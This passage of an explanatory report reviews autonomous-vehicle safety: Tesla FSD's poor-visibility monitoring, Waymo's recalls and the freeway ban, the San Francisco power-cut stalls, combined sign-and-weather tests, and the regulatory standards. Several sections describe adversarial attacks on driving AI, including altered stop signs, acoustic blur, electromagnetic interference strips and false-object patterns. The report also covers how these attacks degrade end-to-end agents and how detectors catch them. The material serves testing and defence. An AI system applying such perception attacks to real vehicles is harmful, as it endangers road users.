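Tesla's general safety figures also do not show how well FSD handles glare, fog or dust, because they cover all conditions together. According to Teslarati's *Tesla plans big safety improvements for Full Self-Driving v15* (2026), Tesla reports 5.1 to 5.7 million miles between major collisions with FSD engaged, compared with its estimate of 699,000 for the average American car. The figure for Teslas driven by humans with active safety features is about 2.1 million, which reduces FSD's advantage from roughly sevenfold to between 2.4 and 2.7 times. If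 drivers switch FSD off when fog comes in, those dangerous miles count as manual driving, so the comparison could favour FSD even if it were worse than a human in fog.

### Knowing when the cameras cannot see

An object detector produces the same output for an empty road as for a road it cannot see. Suppose there is a car ahead in 1 per cent of moments, and the detector misses it 2 per cent of the time in clear air but 90 per cent of the time in glare. When it reports nothing, the probability that a car is there after all is

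$$P(\text{car} \mid \text{no detection}) = \frac{0.01\,m}{0.01\,m + 0.99}$$

where *m* is the miss rate, and the formula ignores false detections. In clear air this is about one in 5,000. In glare it is about one in 110, barely better than the one in 100 before the detector looked. A planner that treats both outputs as "clear road" will drive at the same speed in both cases. It needs a separate monitor to tell it how far the detector can be trusted.

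Such a monitor can fail to detect the condition. Fog thickens gradually and has no edge, and a fogged image can resemble a grey road under a grey sky. If the monitor is a neural network, it must be trained on enough examples. NHTSA has asked how many images of fog, glare and dust Tesla used to train and test its two monitors, the "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and the "Vision Failsafe Ranker", and how often each missed the condition or raised a false alarm.

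A correct alert can also come too late. The regulator wants separate figures for how long the system takes to recognise an obscurity after it comes into view, then to issue the alert, and then to disengage. The car keeps moving during each of these delays and while the driver responds. If a car enters the 50-metre fog at 100 km/h and alerts its driver immediately, the driver might take two and a half seconds to respond and then brake gently at 3 m/s² to reach 69 km/h. The car would cover almost 140 metres at speeds from which it could not stop in time. To avoid this, the monitor has to recognise the fog bank before the car enters it, or get a warning from a map service or another vehicle.

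A monitor set to respond earlier raises more false alarms. If dangerous visibility occurs in one minute of driving in 1,000, and the monitor raises a false alarm in 1 per cent of the other minutes, drivers will get about ten false alerts for every real one. Many will learn to ignore the alerts. In 2024 Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. This would make false alarms less annoying, but also make real alerts easier to miss. NHTSA has asked Tesla why it made the change and what safety tests, if any, supported it. It has also asked what Tesla did to reduce false detections and needless braking in poor visibility, and whether this caused the system to miss more real hazards.

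A monitor that uses the same cameras as the detector may fail in the same conditions. It can partly compensate by checking for objects that should be visible. If a map places a road sign 80 metres ahead and the camera does not detect it until 30 metres, visibility is probably poor, though a sign that is never detected may simply be missing. A second kind of sensor gives more direct evidence. If radar tracks a car that the camera has lost, something is wrong with the camera's view. A cloud of LiDAR echoes just in front of the sensor indicates fog, even when the LiDAR is no longer useful for detecting cars. A second sensor can therefore be worth fitting even if it is no better than the camera at detecting objects.

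With driver assistance, the warning works only if the driver is attentive, and changing its colour would do little to help a driver who is asleep. In October 2026 a Tesla drove into a closed section of motorway in Fairfield, California, and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. The driver reportedly told investigators that he had been asleep with FSD engaged. Investigators have not confirmed that FSD was active or that poor visibility played any part.

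A driverless vehicle has to respond by itself. It can slow down to match its sensors' reduced range, and leave the road if visibility falls below the limit of its operational design domain. Stopping in the lane is its worst option in fog because the drivers behind cannot see it.

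## Floods, closed lanes and dark traffic lights

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo robotaxi came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road in San Antonio, Texas. The car detected the water, slowed down and drove in, and the flood swept it away, according to Engadget's *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways*. In fog or glare, by contrast, cameras may not detect a hazard at all.

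Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles because, on higher-speed roads, they "may slow but not stop" when they detect a flooded lane that they might be unable to cross. This is Waymo's own description of the defect, which NHTSA published in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026).

### Why slowing down was not enough

The main failure was in the decision. Perception had supplied the important fact, that the water might be impassable, but the planner chose a response suited to a puddle. Slowing down helps in shallow water, where fast-moving tyres lose contact with the road. It does not stop a car from floating, which depends on depth. A car of mass *m* and floor area *A*, with its floor at height *h*₀ above the road, begins to float at a depth of roughly

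$$h = h_0 + \frac{m}{\rho A}$$

where *ρ* is the density of water. For a car of 2,200 kilograms with a floor of nine square metres and 15 centimetres of clearance, that is about 40 centimetres. Leaks delay floating, but a current can push the car sideways in shallower water because its tyres press less firmly on the road.

Better sensing might also have helped. Cameras and LiDAR generally cannot measure the road under murky water, but software could estimate the depth by comparing the height of the water's surface with the road height stored in a map. Even without an exact depth, the car could have made a better choice. Suppose that losing a car in a flood is as bad as 10,000 minutes of delay, and that turning round adds ten minutes. The car should then turn round if the chance that the water is too deep exceeds one in 1,000.

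The filing does not explain why the software slowed without stopping. Stopping may have conflicted with a rule against stopping in traffic, since a stationary car in a 40 mph lane may be hit from behind.

According to Transport Topics (2026), on the day of the incident Waymo used weather-related controls and map changes to exclude conditions with a raised risk of flooding on higher-speed roads from the fleet's operational design domain, and temporarily suspended service in San Antonio. These were interim limits. Waymo was still developing the final remedy when it filed the report on 6 May, and the recall letter from NHTSA (2026) also lists it as under development. Later in the year, CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reported that Waymo had paused service in Georgia and Texas in May because its cars were entering flooded streets,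 so the first restrictions were apparently not broad enough.

### San Francisco without traffic lights

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's vehicles treat an unlit traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. The vehicles crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Sometimes a vehicle also sends a request to a remote employee to confirm that its choice is safe. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when its fleet was smaller, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. This time many cars sent requests at once, and some waited in the road for an answer.

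The cars made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes each in the affected area, according to Waymo data that a city supervisor quoted at a hearing in March 2026. A Waymo spokesperson told The Voice of San Francisco, a local news site, that just over 800 of its cars entered the area between noon and 11 p.m., so some must have stopped more than once. Other accounts describe more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, probably because they count each stop as a separate car.

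A simple queue shows how such a backlog grows. If requests arrive at a rate of *λ* per minute and *c* assistants take *s* minutes over each one, the number waiting after *t* minutes of overload is about

$$B(t) = \left(\lambda - \frac{c}{s}\right)t$$

Suppose 20 assistants are available to one city and each request takes two minutes, so together they can handle ten requests a minute. At eight requests a minute the queue stays short, but at 15 a minute it reaches 300 cars after an hour, and the last car waits half an hour. Every waiting car also obstructs others, which may then need help too.

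Waymo has about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time. They serve a fleet of about 3,000 vehicles, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). On average, that should have been enough assistants. If all 7,000 crossings had required confirmation and the requests had arrived evenly over 11 hours, the assistants would have received about 11 a minute, which 70 people could handle if each request took less than about six minutes. The backlog must therefore have had another cause, such as a sharp peak, repeated requests or assistants busy with other cities. Chinmay Jain, a product director at Waymo, told the hearing that the cars coped at first and that the problem grew as the power cut continued into the evening.

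CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* adds that mobile phone service failed and the cars lost contact with their base. Waymo's account does not mention this. Billy Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, told CBS News that the cars could have pulled over without a connection, and blamed regulators for requiring one. He argues that less human involvement would be safer. The 7,000 crossings offer some support for his view, but Waymo does not say how many a human had confirmed.

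SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that the stalled Waymo vehicles also delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at the substation. Emergency staff called Waymo's hotline 31 times and once spent 53 minutes on hold. A state law now requires operators to put first responders through to a person within 30 seconds. Waymo's roadside teams and tow trucks retrieved 62 cars, and first responders had to move two more.

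Waymo can now message its whole fleet about a regional power cut, so that cars can cross dark junctions without requesting confirmation, as Jain explained in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026). Provided that the message reaches the cars, this removes the bottleneck when power cuts cause mass requests, but it does not cover every other cause. On 4 July 2026, Waymo vehicles again contributed to gridlock in San Francisco during the holiday celebrations. The mayor then called for state standards for major events and emergencies, according to *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026).

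### Closed ramps and construction zones

A closed lane can be harder to notice than a power cut because it may differ from an open lane only by a sign and a row of cones. In June 2026 Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles because they could enter freeway construction zones and drive through them at speed. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes two groups of incidents.

In Phoenix, one car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones that road authorities had planned. The software did not recognise the signs. In the San Francisco Bay Area, seven cars on 18 May drove between cones into freeway lanes under construction. In Denver, by contrast, a man could hold a Waymo in place with a few cones. Elliot Slade, a passenger in a Waymo that drove through a construction zone in May, told CBS News that it sped up despite the signs, the lights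 and the police in the distance.

According to Waymo, the software in the Bay Area incidents gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, did not recognise the construction zone, or both. A planner that adds up weighted penalties can make the same mistake for either reason. Suppose it chooses between staying behind a hazard, which carries a penalty *H*, and entering a lane that is closed with probability *q*. If driving in a closed lane carries a penalty *Z*, the planner enters it when

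$$H > qZ$$

If *H* is 2 points, *Z* is 10 and the car is only 10 per cent confident that the lane is closed, the expected penalty for entering is 1 point. That is less than *H*, so the car drives between the cones. Raising either the confidence to 50 per cent or the penalty to 50 points would keep it out. Waymo's remedy addressed both causes by improving recognition and giving construction zones more weight. It also makes the car slow down when it may already be in a construction zone.

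The Phoenix incidents also suggest a problem with maps. The closures were planned, so the information existed before the cars arrived. If *r* cars an hour head for a closed ramp and the closure takes *L* hours to appear in the fleet's map, about *rL* cars have to rely on their sensors alone. With ten cars an hour and a half-hour delay, that is five cars. If the first car to reach the closure reports it and Waymo warns the others within six minutes, only about one more car arrives unwarned. Waymo says it has changed its operations to identify planned construction better, but sudden closures will still reach the map late.

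All driverless vehicles had the new software by 29 June, and Waymo had begun to resume freeway driving on 25 June.

### California closes its freeways to Waymo

The update did not solve the problem. Eight more incidents occurred in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November, according to recall documents cited in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). The last three probably involved the cars that entered a construction zone on US Highway 101 near Burlingame.

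Another Waymo tried to pass highway patrol cars during a "traffic break" on Interstate 280, and several officers had to block it with their cars. In a traffic break, Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, a patrol car turns on its lights and weaves slowly across all the lanes to hold traffic back, often so that workers can clear debris. No sign announces the manoeuvre. Hogan found it confusing when he first encountered one, but he still slowed down and stayed behind the police.

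On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state as an "imminent hazard to public safety". The order covers commercial service and driverless testing and has no end date, according to Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026). State rules adopted in April let the DMV impose such restrictions without closing the whole service. The DMV noted that the latest incidents had happened despite earlier restrictions and corrective actions. Before the DMV lifts the order, Waymo must show that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. Waymo also suspended freeway trips in its other markets.

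On 19 November Waymo filed two recalls, each covering 4,488 vehicles. One concerns closed freeway lanes. The company is still working on the remedy, and the cars are staying off freeways until it is ready.

### An officer disappears from view

The second recall concerns police hand signals. On 8 May 2026, a Waymo stopped fully at the line when an officer directing traffic at a junction signalled it to stop, according to TecnoAndroid's *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi*. Passing traffic then hid the officer. The junction appeared clear, and the car moved off and hit a vehicle coming out from behind a large obstruction, according to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026).

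The car had obeyed the signal correctly, so better recognition of gestures might not have prevented the crash. The software also had to keep the instruction in force while the officer was out of sight. If an officer holds traffic for 30 seconds on average, and the order is equally likely to end at any moment, the chance that it still applies after a three-second obstruction is

$$e^{-3/30} \approx 0.90$$

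Waiting is therefore much safer than treating the missing officer as permission to go. But a car that waited indefinitely could block the junction after the officer had left. At some point it needs other evidence, such as the movement of nearby traffic, or help from a remote assistant, which may be slow to come when many cars need it at once.

Waymo finished updating the fleet on 6 November, The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports.

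### One fleet with the same weakness

Human drivers also miss closures, but they differ in eyesight, experience and caution. Cars with the same software and map are more likely to make the same mistake in the same place, which would explain why five incidents occurred on one day in Phoenix and seven on one day in the Bay Area.

Suppose 100 cars pass a badly marked closure, each with a 5 per cent chance of entering it. If their errors are independent, about five enter, and the chance that more than 15 do is tiny. If the software fails for every car on 5 per cent of nights, the average is still five, but on those nights all 100 enter. Emergency services have to plan for the second case. But shared software also means that one correction can reach every car within days.

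A recall may not correct the fault, however. Waymo recalled its fleet in December 2025 after cars passed stopped school buses. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) limits the affected software to releases from 20 August until 5 November that year, which suggests an update introduced the fault. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the remedy had failed, because most of the reported violations came after Waymo said it had deployed the fix.

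### Keeping the car away or teaching it to cope

The number of failures of any one kind is

$$N = e f$$

where *e* is how often the fleet meets the situation and *f* is the chance that a car handles it badly. Narrowing the operational design domain reduces *e*, while better software reduces *f*.

A restriction takes effect faster than a software fix and is easier to verify. Waymo applied its flood limits on the day of the incident, whereas its construction-zone software reached every car almost six weeks after the decision to restrict freeway driving. Records show whether a car stayed off the freeway, but showing with 95 per cent confidence that it mishandles fewer than 1 per cent of closures takes about 300 varied closures without a failure. The fleet may take months to meet that many in ordinary service, and each encounter exposes road workers to danger. Staged closures and tests with a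 specialist behind the wheel, which Waymo plans to continue, are safer ways to gather the evidence.

But an operator can exclude only the conditions it can anticipate. Rain forecasts and roadwork schedules give some warning, while a burst water main, a police traffic break or a substation fire gives almost none. A car already on the road when conditions change must also be able to leave it safely. During the San Francisco power cut, Waymo kept service running at first because its protocol was to let passengers finish their trips. It later had the cars pull over and returned them to their depots in waves.

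Keeping automated vehicles off freeways can make trips longer and more expensive, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026). It also moves trips to streets with more junctions and pedestrians, though at lower speeds. For a known, serious weakness, such as the one in construction zones, the restriction should still come first and stay in place until tests show that the car can cope. But a restriction cannot replace a general ability to recognise an unfamiliar closure and stop before entering it.

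### A good crash record and its gaps

Waymo reports on its safety page that its vehicles have 92 per cent fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse than human drivers. It has since raised its figure for serious crashes to 95 per cent, and gives 88 per cent for San Francisco alone. Waymo produced all of these comparisons itself. The most independent finding comes from the Los Angeles Times, which analysed federal data for *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) and found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles is falling. That trend is encouraging, but it doesn't show how Waymo compares with human drivers.

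Most of the incidents in this section involved no crash, so they do not refute the crash figures. A patient may die because a stalled robotaxi blocked an ambulance, but that death would not raise the collision rate. A CNN investigation, summarised in Maxwell's (2026) *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones*, found that the cars may reduce many of the risks of human driving while disrupting emergency services and having close calls with pedestrians and cyclists.

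An average over all roads is also a poor measure of risk in a rare situation. Waymo reports no collisions or injuries in the 11 closed-lane incidents of October and November. Even if each incident had a 24 per cent chance of a collision, all 11 would pass without one about 5 per cent of the time. The lack of collisions so far is therefore weak evidence that a robotaxi can enter a construction zone without hitting a worker.

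## Tests and standards for disturbances that occur together

Most of the experiments described so far changed one thing at a time, such as a sign, a laser signal or the weather. On a road, these disturbances can coincide. An attacker who puts a printed pattern on a sign needs no extra effort to combine it with fog, because the pattern will still be there when fog arrives.

### An altered stop sign in glare and fog

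Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, tested combinations of disturbances for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. In the CARLA simulator, a car approaches a stop sign at 30 mph while five object detectors trained on everyday photographs process the camera images. Each detector outputs a confidence between 0 and 1 that a stop sign is present, and values below 0.20 count as zero. The researchers track the mean of the five values and their standard deviation, which measures how much the detectors disagree.

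The researchers calculate a stopping distance of about 26 metres for a one-second reaction on a dry road, and the tests use 25.55 metres. An approach is in the safe region if the detectors' mean confidence reaches 0.75 while the car is still farther than that from the sign. The mean must then stay above 0.75, because a later drop could make the car release its brakes. This criterion is strict, because if one detector misses the sign completely, the other four must have an average confidence of 0.94.

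One set of 972 runs covers every combination of three levels each of cloud, rain, fog, sun direction and sun height with four degrees of obstruction. Another 1,056 runs use more extreme weather and add trees, graffiti, printed patches and a sign with altered contrast, texture and colour. Many approaches reached the safe region, but Vassilev and colleagues do not report how many failed. The table shows the eight simulated failures they describe in detail.

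| Scene | Mean confidence at 25.55 m | Distance at which confidence was finally high |
|---|---|---|
| Altered sign, clear day | 0.40 | 8 m |
| Altered sign, sun glare | 0.40 | 8 m |
| Altered sign, dense fog, low sun | 0.02 | 11–12 m |
| Sign partly behind an ambulance, clear day | about 0 | 13.5 m |
| Same, rain at night | about 0 | 12.5 m |
| Same, heavy rain by day | 0.05 | 11–12 m |
| Same, cloud, rain and fog at night | about 0 | 11–12 m |
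| Sign partly behind a tree, extreme rain, fog, low sun | 0.70 | 8 m |

### Is the combination worse than its parts?

Let *c*₀ be the confidence for a normal sign in clear weather, *c_A* for an altered sign, *c_W* for a normal sign in bad weather, and *c_AW* for both together. The combination lowers confidence by more than the sum of the separate effects if

$$(c_0 - c_{AW}) > (c_0 - c_A) + (c_0 - c_W)$$

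The glare result does not meet this condition, because confidence at the stopping distance was 0.40 with or without glare. Closer in, at about 20 metres, the altered sign scored higher with glare (0.82) than without it (0.60). The glare itself is questionable because the simulated sun was ten degrees below the horizon, which the study elsewhere describes as night.

Fog lowered confidence in the altered sign by a further 0.38, from 0.40 to 0.02, so practically no detector reported it. The combined effect is greater than the sum of the separate effects only if the same fog lowers confidence in a normal sign by less than 0.38. Vassilev and colleagues do not report the drop for a normal sign. They show that fog alone impairs one of the detectors, and fog this dense might hide any sign, altered or not.

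The ambulance alone caused a failure on a clear day, and bad weather delayed detection by only another metre or two. The study therefore shows that altered or obstructed signs can be missed in bad weather and that fog can make detection worse, but it does not show that the combined effect is greater than the sum of the separate effects.

Two disturbances can still together cause a failure that neither causes alone. The tests used the dry stopping distance even in rain, but the researchers' formula gives a stopping distance of about 51 metres on a wet road with a grip of 0.25. Suppose rain does not affect the camera, and the car detects a normal sign at 60 metres and an altered one at 40. It can stop in time for the altered sign on a dry road and for the normal sign on a wet one, but not for the altered sign on a wet road.

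In a small test with a real, human-driven vehicle, the detectors failed in similar ways when a person partly hid the sign. At 25 mph, all five missed it at the stopping distance of 19 metres. Their standard deviation was close to zero, so agreement between detectors does not prove that they are right. At 10 mph, their mean dropped briefly from 0.85 to 0.15 about ten metres from the sign.

These are all component-level results from cameras alone. The study did not include a tracker, which might have bridged a short drop in confidence, or a map, which might have contained the sign.

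### Camera attacks on complete driving agents

*AD²* measures how attacks on camera images affect the driving itself. It tests two end-to-end agents, Transfuser and Interfuser, in CARLA on one 1,130-metre route with dense traffic. Both agents combine cameras with other sensors, but the three attacks alter only the camera images. The first adds the blur that sound waves can cause by disturbing a camera's image stabiliser, the second adds coloured strips like those from electromagnetic interference, and the third adds faint patterns that make object detectors report objects that aren't there. The attacker has no access to the agents' internals.

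The driving score starts from the percentage of the route completed, *R*, and multiplies it by a penalty for every infraction:

$$DS = R \times \prod_j p_j^{\,n_j}$$

Here *n_j* is the number of infractions of type *j*. The factor *p_j* is 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for hitting a vehicle, 0.65 for hitting a fixed object, 0.7 for running a red light and 0.8 for running a stop sign. Two collisions with vehicles reduce a perfect score of 100 to 36. The table gives the scores under blur.

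| Blurred images | Transfuser | Interfuser |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 74.2 |
| One in 11 | 36 | 70 |
| One in 4 | 18 | 26.1 |
| All | 0.13 | 1.5 |

With every image blurred, Transfuser had 11 collisions and ran three red lights. Interfuser completed only 9 per cent of the route. A low score does not always mean dangerous driving. Under severe interference in every image, Transfuser scored 0.26 with no infractions, because it got stuck after about three metres.

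The collapse under continuous blur is too large to attribute to chance, but the smaller differences are unreliable. Interfuser has a safety controller that makes it cautious, and it ran out of time on the route even without an attack. In three of the nine interference tests it scored 100, better than its normal 74.2. Slight changes in an agent's actions also change how the surrounding traffic behaves, so one run per setting on one route cannot separate a modest effect from chance.

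The same paper presents a detector that compares three overlapping camera views with each other and with the previous images. It classified all 4,450 test samples correctly and took 0.16 milliseconds per sample. The test used a different route from the training data but the same three attacks. The detector can only label a sample "benign" or as one of those attacks, so it has no separate label for a lens blurred by rain or dirt.

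*AD²* did not test an attacker who knows about the detector, and argues that a suitable sound or interference pattern would be hard to produce. It also does not connect the detector to a driving response. It suggests handing over to a backup controller that brings the car to a safe stop, but an attacker could then stop the car with a short burst of blur. A camera-only detector also does not protect against false LiDAR data, and would not be enough against an attack on several sensors at once, like the one Khan and colleagues simulated.

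### What a clean test can prove

The detector's perfect result is less conclusive than it looks. If each test fails independently with probability *p*, the chance that *n* tests all pass is (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*. The highest failure rate that still leaves a 5 per cent chance of a clean result is

$$p_{max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The detector raised no false alarms on 1,780 normal samples, so with 95 per cent confidence its false-alarm rate is below about 0.17 per cent. At 20 images a second, a rate just under that limit would still produce a false alarm roughly every 30 seconds. The samples came from one route and were not fully independent, which weakens the result further.

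If a whole vehicle completes 3,000 independent runs without a failure, engineers can be 95 per cent confident that its failure rate is below about 0.1 per cent. A fleet that passes 10,000 stop signs a day could still fail at up to ten of them. One failure in the 3,000 runs raises this limit to about 0.16 per cent. If engineers then change the software, the earlier runs do not directly measure the new version, which strictly needs 3,000 runs of its own.

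The limit also applies only when conditions are drawn in the same way as in the test. If one run in 1,000 includes an altered sign in fog, and the vehicle fails every such run, its average failure rate is only 0.1 per cent. But an adversary can make the vehicle fail every time by putting up the sign on a foggy road.

Testing each combination separately would keep a rare one from being lost in the average, but the number of runs grows quickly. Running each of the 972 combinations in the sign study 3,000 times would take 2.9 million runs. Using ten levels of each weather factor instead of three would give 400,000 combinations, even before repeating any runs. Vassilev and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest sampling combinations at random, or guiding the search by the scenes that have caused the most trouble.

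A guided search, like the simulated hostile drivers described earlier, is much better at finding failures than random testing. But its failure rate does not estimate the rate on the road, because the search concentrates on difficult scenes. Even if it finds no failures, a more skilful adversary may still succeed, which is why tests of image-model defences need adaptive attacks as well as random images. Developers need random runs to estimate everyday risk and guided searches to look for weaknesses that someone could exploit.

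### Safety or cybersecurity?

Standards divide the work differently, mainly by the cause of the danger. The table summarises the main documents and their status in late 2026.

| Document | Danger it addresses | Evidence it requires | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Faults in electronics and software | Hazard ratings, safety requirements, software tests | Second edition, 2018 |
| ISO 21448 | Limited performance and foreseeable misuse | Design measures, verification, validation, activities during operation | Published 2022 |
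| ISO/SAE 21434 | Cyberattacks | Threat analysis, security goals, verification | Published 2021 |
| UN Regulation 155 | Cyberattacks | Certified management system, risk assessment, vehicle tests | In force |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Unsafe behaviour of AI components | A reasoned safety case for the AI | Published 2024 |
| Draft UN Regulation 185 | Unsafe automated driving | Audited safety management, safety case, tests, monitoring | Not yet in force |

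ISO 21448 covers failures that are not faults under ISO 26262, such as when a camera working as designed misses a pedestrian in fog. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes the standard as a framework for arguing that such shortcomings create no unreasonable risk. According to *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), the standard is directly relevant to rare and unfamiliar scenes.

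Under ISO/SAE 21434, engineers carry out a threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA) to identify what an attacker could do, how, and what damage could result. *Integrating of Attack Patterns and Threat Modeling to Support Security Analysis* (2026) proposes to make this more systematic by combining STRIDE, a checklist of threat types, with CAPEC, a public catalogue of attack patterns. Such a catalogue is helpful only if it includes attacks on the driving scene as well as on the software.

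A printed sign, a laser and a cone fit these categories unevenly, because none of them needs access to the vehicle's network. The UN Economic Commission for Europe's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) defines cybersecurity as protection from "cyber threats to electrical or electronic components". A laser that sends false echoes into a LiDAR fits this definition fairly well, because the LiDAR is an electronic component. A sign with a sticker only reflects light, so it fits only if "cyber threat" includes anything designed to mislead software. A cone that makes the car wait probably does not fit, because every component detects it correctly.

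ISO 21448 can cover limitations of an image model, a sensor or a cautious planning rule. But "misuse" ordinarily refers to people who use the vehicle wrongly, which would exclude a stranger who puts up a sticker to mislead the vehicle. A safety team could leave the sticker to the security team, which might exclude it because nobody has broken into the vehicle.

The two approaches also treat probability differently. ISO 26262 rates a hazard partly by how often people are exposed to it. Safety analysts who rate combined disturbances the same way might dismiss a sign with misleading stains in fog as too rare to matter, but an adversary can copy the stains onto a sign on a busy road and wait for fog. Security analysts would also miss the danger if they considered the altered sign only in clear weather.

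Manufacturers could close the gap under the existing rules by analysing the same scene from both sides. Regulation 155 leaves some room for this, because it defines a threat broadly as a potential cause of an unwanted incident and requires the risk assessment to consider interactions with external systems. The approval authority checks the manufacturer's documents and tests a sample of its security measures, focusing on the risks rated high in the assessment. It must refuse approval if the assessment is not exhaustive, but it may not notice that an attack has been left out if it also thinks of cybersecurity as protection from hackers.

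ISO/PAS 8800 applies specifically to AI and requires a convincing argument, supported by evidence, that the AI components are safe enough. It adapts ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 for this purpose, so a manufacturer that follows it may still need ISO/SAE 21434 for deliberate attacks.

### The UN rules for automated driving

On 24 June 2026, UNECE's vehicle forum adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems. It held two votes because the countries belong to two agreements, as The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* explains. Under the 1958 agreement, countries accept each other's approvals. The United States, Canada and China voted under a 1998 agreement, which has no mutual recognition.

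The version for the 1958 agreement is draft Regulation 185. Under a treaty notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, countries have six months to object. The regulation takes effect unless more than one-fifth of them object, so the earliest it could start is the end of January 2027. WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) had given an expected start date about a month after the June vote.

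WAM lists the evidence that manufacturers must provide. They need an audited safety management system, and must show through simulation, track tests and road trials that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. Its driving must at least match that of a competent human. They must also record safety data in the vehicle, keep monitoring its performance after approval, and show that their test environments are credible.

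The rules contain few fixed thresholds. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation, reports that a Japanese representative said the drafts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), from Sidley, describes a safety case as a structured, evidence-based argument that the vehicle is safe enough for the market. This approach suits combined disturbances better than a fixed list of tests, which a manufacturer could pass by preparing for those scenes alone. However, the quality of the assessment then depends heavily on whether the assessor notices what the argument leaves out.

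Draft guidance from spring 2026 would help with testing disturbances that occur together. In the proposals summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), manufacturers would judge their test coverage by operating environment, driving skills, scenario types and traffic rules, and by how these depend on one another. They would also describe dependencies between operating conditions. Assessors could run confirmatory tests inside, at the edge of or outside the operational design domain. They could therefore ask for a test of an altered sign in fog, but none of the proposals specifically requires one.

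The draft regulation also prohibits unreasonable disruption to traffic, which could apply to a robotaxi trapped by cones even if nobody is in danger. A British proposal clarifies that ordinary waiting, such as at an unprotected turn, does not count as unreasonable disruption. Another would require the vehicle to have a way to detect and respond to instructions from police and other road-safety staff, such as written signs. A manufacturer could not meet that requirement by having the software ignore all text in the scene, though it could let a remote operator respond instead.

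The working group lists remote assistance and connectivity among the topics that the original rules do not address. Regulation 155 has a related gap, according to a British paper in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155* (2026). The regulation requires manufacturers to manage risks from their suppliers, but a robotaxi operator is a customer rather than a supplier. An attacker who broke into the operator's computers might send unauthorised requests to its vehicles, and the new rules allow operators to end automated driving remotely. The paper proposes that manufacturers identify such risks and tell operators what minimum security their workstations need.
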